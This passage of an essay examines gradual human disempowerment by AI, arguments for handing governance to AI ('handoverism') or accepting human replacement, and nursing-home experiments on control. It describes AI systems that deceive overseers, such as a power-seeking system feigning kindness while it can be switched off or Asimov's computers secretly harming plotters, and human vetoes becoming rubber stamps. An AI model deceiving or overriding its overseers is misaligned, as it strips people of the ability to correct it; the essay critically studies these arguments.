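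Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Perhaps more importantly, these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the wages on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent.

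Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the army, and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. According to the paper, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in educating their people, which helped turn both countries into democracies two generations later. The government of an oil state needs its citizens less, because it can live on oil revenue instead of taxes and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

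Culture depends on people to survive, so an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful an ideology can become.

AI could supply the labour, the revenue, the policing and the audience for ideas. A firm that employed no people would pay no wages. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble an oil state, and its automated police would not refuse orders. Ideas could also spread among machines without benefiting any human community. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a short prompt can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

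Even a healthy government can do harm when it tries to repair a damaged economy. Suppose it taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If they ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give officials more power over what people may read. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

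The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, which describes the teacher's world fairly well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic necessities, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, since people with so little influence could hardly prevent it.

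### A firm whose managers slow it down

Ball's company can show how a human veto might fail. In a hypothetical market, two freight firms use the same AI system to set prices, plan routes and negotiate contracts. At the first, a manager must approve every contract, which takes a day. The second lets the system sign within a minute. Customers shipping fresh fish go to the second firm, and others follow when it cuts its prices.

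The first firm's managers could save time by reviewing only the largest contracts, or one in every hundred. They could also approve whatever the system recommends, which would make them little better than the official John Danaher called a rubber stamp. They would still have a formal veto, but it would change very little. If they insisted on reading everything, the firm would lose its customers and then its investors.

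Kulveit and colleagues describe other pressures that would begin before the system outperformed the managers. The firm must pay social security contributions for a human manager and follow safety and working-hours laws, while few equivalent costs or rules apply to AI systems. Young people who expect machines to take over freight management will also be reluctant to spend years learning it. After a decade, the first firm might struggle to hire anyone who could judge a contract.

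A law requiring human approval at every firm would help for a while. But the more money the delay cost firms, the more they would gain by evading the law or moving to a country without one. Kulveit and colleagues accept that restrictions like this, including the reserved domains they suggest, would probably serve mostly as stopgaps. Even honest oversight can fail, because an institution may correctly identify a failure and still do nothing if it fears liability or moves too slowly, as a commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out.

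The owners of the second firm could still order the system to stop, so humans seem to keep their primacy there. However, stopping it would ruin the firm, and the losses would grow each year as the rest of the economy sped up. Modern societies couldn't give up electricity without ruin either, and nobody thinks electricity governs them. But the owners would depend on a system that also made their decisions, including choosing the routes and signing the contracts.

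### Replies and later work

Many people expect ownership to protect them, because humans would keep the profits if citizens held shares in AI companies or governments taxed those companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The landowners stayed comfortable for a long time, which suggests that owners can lose influence well before they lose their wealth.

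In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern in the replies he received. Critics who see a problem in the economy expect the state to solve it, and those who see a problem in the state expect culture to solve it. He finds this especially common among people who specialise in one of these systems. Each answer is reasonable by itself, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But all of these systems would come to rely less on humans at the same time, and each would come under more strain if it also had to fix another's problems.

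This is a good answer to critics who only shift the problem elsewhere, but it doesn't show that every institution would give way. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, apparently because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived. It is only a partial counterexample, since it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. But it does suggest that laws people entrench while governments still need their work and taxes might outlast that need.

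*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges a different assumption, that technological progress would continue without interruption while people lost their influence. It finds this assumption in both the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The objection is fair, since building AI takes enormous factories, power stations and years of political peace. If millions of people lost their incomes and rioted, or elected governments that closed the data centres, progress might stop before people had lost all their influence. Kulveit and colleagues do consider unrest, but they expect AI to help governments predict and prevent it, which would work only if the surveillance were in place before the riots began.

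Salib and Goldstein's work on a different danger is also relevant to the argument. If comparative advantage keeps human labour valuable, institutions will still need people and will still face some pressure to serve them. But being useful does not bring much influence. People who maintain servers could be well paid and still have no say over what the servers are used for. Their share of the economy could also shrink every year while their pay rose.

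Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own, while Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property so that they have something to lose. They disagree largely because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Salib and Goldstein want to keep the peace with systems that could fight humans over conflicting goals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans could lose influence even to obedient systems, and letting those systems accumulate wealth would speed up that loss. Nobody yet knows which kind people will build, and they may well build both.

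Other work has looked for arrangements that would stay stable after machines match human abilities. In July 2025, researchers including some who wrote the paper held a workshop in Vancouver on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", subtitled "Are there any good ones?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) Kulveit and colleagues had already written that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues are more hopeful that research could produce a plan.

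### A share that depends on permission

Humans might keep a share of influence only because much stronger AI systems chose to respect it. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* retells a similar story, Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four vast computers run the world economy in peace and prosperity, but they seem to make occasional mistakes that hurt people who are plotting against them. The World Co-ordinator, a human, learns with both relief and dread that the mistakes are deliberate. The computers have concluded that the best way to protect humanity is to keep it from making certain decisions.

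His dread seems reasonable even though nobody in the story is worse off. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he lives well only as long as his master allows it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes the same complaint about AI companies: "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship". On this view, a veto that AI systems could cancel gives humans no real power, even if the systems always obey it.

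People who want real influence might still disagree about whether such a veto is enough. Someone who wants human choices to affect what happens would be satisfied as long as the systems obeyed. Ball would not be, because humans would have forfeited their primacy and received part of it back as a favour. People who want a share in governing for the recognition it gives them might also find it less satisfying if they received it as a favour.

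Salib and Goldstein would say that humans' share of influence need not depend on AI systems' kindness, because the systems would profit by keeping the bargain. One of their footnotes describes a case that shows how this could fail. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, and the country lost a great deal. Salib and Goldstein cite the case to explain why AI systems would need legal protection from humans, but if AI were the stronger party, humans would be in the position of the persecuted merchants. Trading with those merchants was worth far more to Portugal than persecuting them, but the inquisitors gained from the persecution while others bore most of the loss.

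Weak parties sometimes keep their rights for a long time. Luxembourg could not defeat France or Germany, yet its citizens don't seem to think their elections are a sham. They are safer because neither neighbour could seize the country without trouble from the other. Humans might likewise want several AI powers to guarantee their share of influence, so that no single one could revoke it. But those powers would compete with one another, and competition made the freight managers' veto useless. A single dominant AI system could protect the veto from competition, but nothing would stop that system from cancelling it.

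## The view that AI should take the lead or take our place

If humans could keep a share of influence only with the permission of stronger AI systems, it may seem more honest to let those systems lead and concentrate on making them good. Some people go further and would accept humanity's disappearance if something better came after it. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander (2026) complains that critics often treat these two views as one. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worries about the dangers of AI, says the second view, successionism, is more or less what AI safety exists to prevent. But he finds the first, "handoverism", plausible because aligned AI systems in control might serve people's own interests well.

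It is hard to say how many people agree with him. Ruxandra Teslo, a writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she described what she heard there in *Handing over humanity* (2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, she estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core jobs inside them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls the belief mainstream among effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview mentioned by Parekh that he expected a "handoff", although Amodei rejects government by AI.

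### Five versions of a handover

Alexander describes five arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The first addresses the danger, also raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI could replace the workers and soldiers whose cooperation a would-be tyrant needs. Whoever commanded the AI could then seize power, and perhaps hold it forever, without the risk that soldiers who believed in democracy would refuse to obey.

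Dividing command of an AI army would not help much. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve any order, they could agree to rule together as an oligarchy. Alexander can imagine a system in which 51 percent of voters approve each order with private digital keys, but he doubts anyone will set it up. He would instead make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group, so that they would refuse to join a coup.

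This is probably the best argument for any kind of handover, because it doesn't assume that AI is wiser than people, only that an army that obeys a handful of people is dangerous. Alexander calls this version "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic but forced four elected governments from office between 1960 and 1997. An AI army would also have to decide for itself what loyalty to democracy required, for instance after a disputed election, and nobody could overrule it.

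In the second version, "President Claude", Alexander imagines a 2028 American election between four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned future version of Claude. The AI can't lie, wants nothing for itself, consults wiser people where it is weak, and holds opinions closer to the reader's than any rival does. He asks whether the reader would vote for it.

The third is a "Parliament of Angels". Each citizen would train an AI representative by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and listing their few disagreements. The representatives would spend thousands of hours negotiating with one another, and each would vote as its citizen would if she were cleverer and better informed, though she could always override it. Alexander wants to combine the advantages of direct democracy with the expertise voters lack. In California, where voters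 decide many proposals directly, he says interest groups try tricks like proposing an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and $10 billion on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggested similar AI delegates as a way for humans to keep their influence, so it is debatable whether this version is a handover.

Parekh lists the fourth as the "Night Watchman", a term political philosophers use for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Under such an AI system, people could presumably run their own towns and firms but could not start a war.

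Alexander calls the fifth version "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo tentatively favours this version, and Parekh calls it his top vision.

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made a distinction that helps in comparing these versions. In a trust handoff, AI systems could overpower people, and people trust them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions. An AI president guarded by human soldiers would be a decision handoff without a trust handoff, and voters could dismiss it after four years. With a Kemalist army, elected humans would still decide nearly everything, but they could never get rid of the army against its will. Alexander's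 weakest version may therefore be harder to undo than his second, and he admits that it would be more "final" than relying on human soldiers.

### Government as a service

Alexander thinks that AI rule seems wrong to people because they see the state as nationalists do. Nationalists believe the state expresses the life of a people and so should be led by one of them, while liberals, he says, see it as a service that provides public order, coordination and redistribution. Cities will let robots collect the rubbish if the robots are safer and cleaner than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He adds that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them.

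But Obama was also a fellow citizen who had to obey the laws he signed, and he left office after eight years. His voters could ignore his race without giving up either safeguard. The comparison with rubbish collection is not quite right either. Residents agree on what they want from a rubbish collector and can see whether they got it, whereas voters disagree about what a government should do. Much of politics consists of that disagreement, and a legislature that coordinates people also decides whose plans must give way.

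Someone could accept that the state is a service and still refuse a handover. If the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals, and some of them want to govern themselves, an AI system cannot achieve that goal for them by governing well. Alexander could reasonably reply that this goal is only one among many, and that people should weigh it against the lives that better government would save. But the case for a handover would then depend on how much people want to govern themselves, which he can't settle by argument.

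He also fears that psychopaths could win elections with propaganda perfected by AI, then divide the future among their friends and keep everyone else quiet with cheap food and entertainment. He thinks that if politics keeps declining at its recent rate for another fifty years, the result will probably be dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. If he is right, defenders of human government can't just point to how well democracies have worked so far. But people who knew how to align a godlike mind perfectly could presumably also build an AI system that helped voters see through propaganda. The danger he describes is at least as good a reason to build such a system, or to slow AI down, as to stop electing humans.

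### A handover after a delay

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, and Teslo calls it the most concrete account of a handover. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. It recommends the new scenario as the least bad plan it knows of. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when developers would otherwise have created it in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

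The plan depends on the two governments regulating AI jointly. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario but is not a listed co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that after several alarming incidents, the American government concludes that it has no control over AI while the race with China continues. The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to thwart it. He says the alternative is an intelligence explosion that either ends the world or leaves it under a permanent oligarchy of technologists. He presents the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask any politician with a different policy whether it would lead to a better outcome.

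Under the plan, people keep the lead for another fourteen years and then hand much of it over in 2040, when the delay ends. The plan therefore has something in common with both Ball's view and Alexander's. Readers disagree about the outcome. Teslo sees a handover, but *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a critical newsletter essay, says that people come to have "gods as servants" and start spreading to other galaxies. Both descriptions could be accurate. If AIs are strong enough to overthrow people, then people are trusting them, even if the AIs have orders to serve. If the AIs also decide what people need, their role is closer to a guardian's than a servant's.

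The newsletter essay argues that neither of the group's scenarios is convincing, and that talk of machine gods reduces the whole subject to whether the gods will be good or evil. Parekh has a related doubt, because he expects billions of AI systems working for eight billion people rather than one or two running everything. Alexander's fifth version does seem to need a single system, or several that agree, because nobody could expect a billion competing systems to settle on one arrangement if asked to arrange the world as they saw fit.

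### How anyone could check

Teslo remarks that it is unclear how people could determine that an AI was benevolent. Alexander's condition is that they determine it "to our own satisfaction", but a skilful liar could satisfy them too. A system that wanted power would have good reason to behave kindly for as long as people could switch it off. People should therefore expect years of good behaviour from a kind system, but also from a patient one that isn't kind. More tests would help only up to a point, because people need to know how the system would behave when nobody could stop it, and they can't observe that until they have lost the ability to stop it.

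Examining the system's internal workings might reveal what it was aiming at, but developers train AI models instead of designing them line by line, and can still interpret only part of the result.

Alexander thinks it is too cynical to assume that every benevolent machine must turn out to be a monster. He alludes to Immanuel Kant's remark that nothing straight was ever made from the crooked timber of humanity, and points out that an industrial machine can cut a right angle to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre. He is right that machines need not have human vices, but we have no instrument that can check a machine's benevolence the way a set square can check a right angle.

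Voters can't verify that human politicians are benevolent either, but democracies don't have to be certain of finding a good leader because they can remove a bad one. If an elected AI president turned out badly, the country might lose four years, provided the president left when voted out. A mistake about the AI in the fifth version would be permanent, so people would need to be far more certain about that system than about any ruler they have ever had.

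### Who would have to agree

Teslo also asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would mean once people no longer decided the direction of their civilisation. Alexander's second version partly answers her, since Americans would have to amend their constitution and then elect the AI. But an AI system that arranges the world would also arrange countries such as Bolivia, whose people have no vote in American elections.

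A defender of the handover could say that nobody asked the farmer about nuclear weapons or the internet, and that hardly anyone has consented to the state they were born in. That is true, but people can often vote against their government or emigrate. If a single AI system governed the world, they would have nowhere to go, and their votes against it would count only if the system allowed them to.

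*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that public consent was needed much earlier. It says that any legitimate democratic process for a technology this important would begin by deciding whether to build it at all, a decision the companies have made for everyone else. In the essay's example, Anthropic and a nonprofit brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company alone decided whether and how to use their answers. The essay therefore considers such exercises little more than market research.

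A handoverist could agree and call for a referendum before anyone builds a superintelligence. Many handoverists seem to think it is too late for that, like the lab employee Teslo quotes, who considers superintelligence unstoppable. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo says some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. If so, having to get the public's consent might help them.

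### Whether people could take authority back

Agreeing to a handover would be a less serious decision if people could reverse it later. Some who expect a handover think that AI systems might return authority to humans after a dangerous period, and they advise keeping parliaments and ministries in the meantime. The systems might use that period to slow technological development, since they may be better than governments at negotiating with one another. People would answer questions about their values and review proposals. A truly benevolent system might even insist on returning authority if it found that people strongly disliked being without it.

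But people who only answer questions and review proposals could lose the ability to govern. Suppose a finance ministry keeps fifty economists to review the budgets that an AI system writes. In the first year, they have all written budgets and can recognise a bad one. Twenty years later, most of them have only read budgets. They can compare two drafts, but they have never had to find money for a hospital and flood relief in the same week. The ministry will probably have delegated its hardest decisions first, because the system helped most with those, and earlier officials had developed their judgment by making them.

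People at the ministry might not notice, since the memos still sound competent and the budgets are good. A minister could let humans write every fifth budget for practice, but she would have to persuade voters to accept a worse one, which would get harder the longer the AI system did well.

*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of success without skill. A friend asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game he had never speedrun, and after a couple of days of prompts he had a new world record. He may well have learned something, but he could hardly have set the record on his own.

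A comment on *rohinmshah's shortform* compares a handover to the founders of a nonprofit passing it on to the people they hire. If all goes well, the founders stay in control until they choose to retire, and the nonprofit then does what they would have done, only better by their own standards, and looks after them in old age. If it goes badly, the new staff throw them out, or the culture drifts and the nonprofit takes a worse direction or fails by taking too much or too little risk. The commenter points out that new staff influence the culture long before the founders leave. The comparison fairly describes what a handoverist hopes for, but humanity, unlike ageing founders, doesn't have to retire and so doesn't need successors.

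It would help to know how far a handover had gone while people could still reverse it. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get reports on how much of the relevant work has been automated. The government would also have to find out whether the people in charge could still do the work themselves, perhaps by making them do it now and then.

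### The argument for replacement

Successionism seems to be much less common than handoverism. Teslo says it isn't popular, though she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Its best-known advocates give different arguments for it.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Robin Hanson later took up the phrase "mind children". Moravec wrote elsewhere that people should give these machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk worried about what digital minds might do to humanity, and Page accused him of speciesism, treating some beings as inferior merely because they were made of silicon.

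Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods by which AI systems learn from trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future of life in place of humanity. Among other things, he wants it to be conscious, and he has warned against racing to build something that isn't.

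Ginevra Davis suggests in "The Silicon Man" (Arena magazine, March 2026) that creating a successor might be humanity's purpose. Teslo quotes her as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Musk, who once argued with Page, has since said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

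None of them gives exactly the following argument, but together they supply its parts:

1. A being's moral worth depends on its mind, and not on its species or the material it is made of.
2. AI systems could have minds far more valuable than human ones.
3. A future that belongs to more valuable beings is a better future.
4. Humans will lose the future anyway, or could keep it only by holding such beings back.
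5. People should therefore accept replacement by AI.

Sutton's reasoning mostly supports the fourth premise, but does little to show that anyone should welcome the result. People still go to the doctor even though death is inevitable. Davis similarly seems to infer what ought to happen from what did happen. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs gave mammals room to spread, but that doesn't mean dinosaurs existed for the sake of mammals. Evolution has no intentions, so the fact that it produced creatures that can mine silicon doesn't show that they exist to mine it.

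### From better beings to replacement

Page's charge of speciesism supports the first premise, which is easy to accept in some form, since a kind and intelligent being made of silicon would surely matter morally. But the term "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. He was defending less intelligent creatures against more intelligent ones who thought their superiority entitled them to do as they liked. Someone who agrees with him might conclude that humans may not mistreat AI systems that can suffer, but would have no reason to conclude that AI systems may replace humans.

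The second premise may be true, but nobody knows how to check it. Intelligence alone is probably not enough to make a being valuable in the sense the argument needs. Bostrom has described a possible future of advanced technology in which no one is conscious, and compared it to "a Disneyland without children". Replacement by such machines would be a catastrophe by Faggella's own standard. There is no agreed test for consciousness in an AI system, so someone who handed the world to an AI successor today could not tell whether it was conscious.

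Even if both premises are true, more valuable beings could exist without replacing anyone. A couple with one child might have a second who was kinder, cleverer and happier, but this would give them no reason to get rid of the first. Moravec's comparison with offspring supports the same conclusion, because parents usually hope that their children will outlive them but don't expect the children to hasten their deaths. His condition that people should leave when they can no longer contribute would also be alarming if anyone applied it to hospital patients.

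Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, objects that value is always value to someone. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues similarly in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that nothing can be important without being important to some creature. If they are right, successionists can't say that replacement would be better for the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be better or worse. They have to say who would benefit. The people whom AI replaced would lose everything, and beings that don't yet exist wouldn't be harmed if they were never created.

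Samuel's objection defeats the appeal to a cosmic purpose but doesn't quite defeat successionism. The successors' lives would be good for the successors once they existed, and a utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness could conclude that this outweighed the human loss. Answering this argument requires the further claim that the happiness of merely possible beings doesn't justify taking the lives of actual ones. Many people believe this, and the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the underlying thought in 1973 when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness reject the distinction, and AI has not changed this old dispute.

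If superior beings already existed and wanted the land and energy that humans use, their interests would count, but it wouldn't follow that they should get everything. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that utilitarians would have to feed everyone to it. Most people think that two groups with claims on the same resources should share them, even if one group would enjoy them more.

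The utilitarian also has a practical reason to leave humans alone. Our galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars. If superior beings left humans the sun, they would give up only about a billionth of one percent of those stars, and humans could carry on. Successionists would need humans to disappear only if humans insisted on keeping all the stars or were likely to attack. Otherwise their own premises support something like the schoolteacher's world, in which people live well on a planet that no longer has much effect on events elsewhere. The schoolteacher would have lost her collective standing, but the argument gives no reason to take anything else from her.

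In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a harder case, in which benevolent and far-sighted aliens had come to manage human affairs and had concluded, for good reasons, that it would be better to remove humans altogether. He thought that someone who sided with the aliens because their reasons were good would have misunderstood the situation, and that the proper question to ask that person was which side he was on. A successionist will call this mere tribalism, but loyalty to humanity may be like loyalty to one's family. Family loyalty is not usually a mistake, even though other families may contain better people, and it is compatible with treating those families decently.

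### Why the belief might spread anyway

Some people find replacement attractive even though the argument for it seems weak. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered an explanation in a LessWrong essay, "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (October 2025). He thinks that progress in AI, and the risk that comes with it, are painful to think about. An engineer may want to see herself as a good person, or even a hero, while believing that her work could help end humanity. To ease this discomfort, she can leave her job, decide that the risk is small, or come to believe that the end of humanity would be good, heroic, or at least inevitable.

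Kulveit takes a biologist's view of such beliefs, in which those that relieve distress spread, whether or not they are true. He expects culture to keep producing new versions, drawing on plenty of material, such as contempt for human failings, sympathy for AI minds and stories about the next stage of cosmic evolution. Resigned handoverism might spread in a similar way, since it is also a relief to think that a kind machine will take care of everything.

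His explanation fits people who build AI and think it dangerous better than it fits everyone else, since most people don't work on AI and so have no guilt about it to relieve. If he is right, successionism should be common in a few neighbourhoods of San Francisco and rare elsewhere. That roughly matches what Teslo reports, though she hasn't looked in many other places.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. A man may believe his wife is innocent because he couldn't bear the alternative, and still be right. To show that replacement would be bad, critics need arguments like Samuel's. But Kulveit's account does affect how much weight to give to the number of believers. If many people close to AI would have come to accept succession anyway to make their work bearable, an outsider has less reason to think they know something he doesn't.

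The belief that humans must keep the lead is open to the same suspicion, because it flatters everyone who holds it. Freud would probably have attributed it to wounded self-love, but that explanation would not show that the belief is false.

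## Experiments on losing control and losing standing

Freud thought that Copernicus and Darwin had wounded human self-love, but he had no way to measure this. Psychologists have since run experiments on people who gain or lose some control over their own lives, and on people who learn that their group is losing its rank. The schoolteacher has kept most of her personal control, while humanity in her time has lost its collective standing. If people need only personal control, she should be fine. Experiments on personal control are easy enough to run, but those on collective standing are harder to apply to her because researchers can't temporarily take away the standing of humanity as a whole.

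### A plant to look after

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment on personal control, in a Connecticut nursing home. As they explained in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they suspected that many residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, gave them some choices about their daily lives, and let each of them look after a plant. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and gave them plants that the staff looked after.

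After three weeks, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being. Their average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. The second-floor residents did slightly worse even though nobody had neglected them and kind people had promised to look after them, much as a benevolent AI system might.

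When Langer and Rodin went back eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. The study became famous for the idea that a plant could halve the death rate. But McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* reports that Langer and Rodin had made a mistake in their calculations, and that in their published correction they called the result "only marginally significant". If the treatment had done nothing, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. The psychologist James Coyne thinks the effect on mortality was probably spurious. According to McKnight's, he also found that other scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times.

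A more basic weakness is that Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to floors, not to individual residents, so they were comparing just two floors. A new nurse on the fourth floor, or a bout of flu on the second, could have produced the same result. They also had happiness ratings for only about half the residents.

Later trials were no larger. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents with 14 others. In a study of 40 residents in Ohio, George Banziger and Sharon Roush used bird feeders instead of plants and added a group that received no message. The administrator told another group, "your happiness is our responsibility". Residents' own ratings of their happiness rose from 4.07 to 5.42 among those who took charge of a feeder and barely changed in the other two groups, according to the World Database of Happiness'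 *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*. By the staff's ratings, however, the group that received no message improved slightly more than the feeder group. The residents who were told that their happiness was the staff's responsibility didn't become less happy, so hearing that someone else will take care of everything apparently does little harm by itself, at least for three weeks.

Correlational research, which covers more people, has found a similar pattern. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* pooled eight studies of how much residents felt controlled by others. Those who felt more controlled had lower psychological well-being, with a correlation of −0.28, so the feeling accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in it. The correlation with physical well-being was 0.02, or practically nothing. These results are much more consistent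 with the finding that the fourth-floor residents were happier than with the claim about the death rate.

Among adults in general, people with a stronger sense of control seem to live longer. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* found this in a national sample over twelve years, even after adjusting for age and other differences. But illness both reduces people's control and shortens their lives, and such adjustments rarely remove that problem completely. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no such link among very old people. It found signs that fatalism might protect them, and speculated that people with little scope for action may do better if they accept that limit.

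Personal control probably matters to people's happiness, though the famous experiment is poor evidence for it. Residents on the fourth floor gained control over plants, bird feeders and how they spent their time. They seem to have been happier, even though they had no more influence than before over events outside the home.

### What happened after the visits stopped

The residents in these experiments gained control, whereas people who lived through the loss of human primacy might be losing it. One experiment from the same period followed residents after their control had ended. In 1976, Richard Schulz published a study in which he divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups of ten. College students visited three of the groups over two months, and the fourth had no visitors. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. Those in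 the second couldn't decide but knew in advance when the student would come. In the third, the student dropped in unannounced. Schulz arranged for all three visited groups to have about the same amount of company.

By the end, residents who controlled the visits were healthier, happier and more active than those whose visitors came unannounced or who had no visitors. But residents who had no control over the visits and knew when to expect them did just as well. Control may have helped mostly by making life predictable. If so, that is good news for the teacher, because a competent AI government might make her life much more predictable than elected governments make ours.

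The student visits then ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years later. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed about the same. Losing a visitor can't fully explain the decline, because residents whose visitors came unannounced lost them too and did not decline. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had come to see themselves as capable, whereas Schulz's residents owed their control to a student who had since left.

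Each group had only ten people, so a few serious illnesses could have produced much of this result. If the result is right, though, losing control is worse than never having had it, and the generation that handed over to AI systems would suffer more than the teacher's generation. The result also suggests that people should be wary of control that lasts only as long as someone else provides it, such as a human veto that AI systems merely chose to respect.

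### Helplessness without learning

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier studied the loss of control by giving dogs electric shocks. Some of the dogs could stop a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Others got shocks of the same length whatever they did. Later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape the shocks by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had lacked control earlier made little effort to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and called this learned helplessness. Other researchers found it in rats, and in students exposed to loud noise instead of shocks, although the human results were less consistent.

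Nearly fifty years later, Maier and Seligman decided that they had got the theory backwards. *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) relies largely on research on rat brains. A long series of shocks activates a cluster of cells in the brainstem, the dorsal raphe nucleus, which makes the rat passive and anxious without any learning. If the rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive as rats that couldn't. When they stimulated it, rats that couldn't stop the shocks behaved as though they could. Passivity is therefore the default response, and animals learn that they have control. A rat that has learned this also copes better with later shocks that it can't stop.

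According to the original theory, the teacher might have learned that effort was useless by growing up under systems she couldn't influence. According to the revised theory, she needs to have controlled something that mattered to her, and a classroom full of children can provide that. A child whose AI tutor solved every problem before it became unpleasant might never learn that effort works. John Danaher has a similar fear, that agency wastes away without use.

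Both versions, however, are about pain, such as that of a shock, and AI leadership might not be painful. Neither theory gives any reason to expect a warm, well-fed laboratory rat to become helpless because it has no say over who runs the laboratory.

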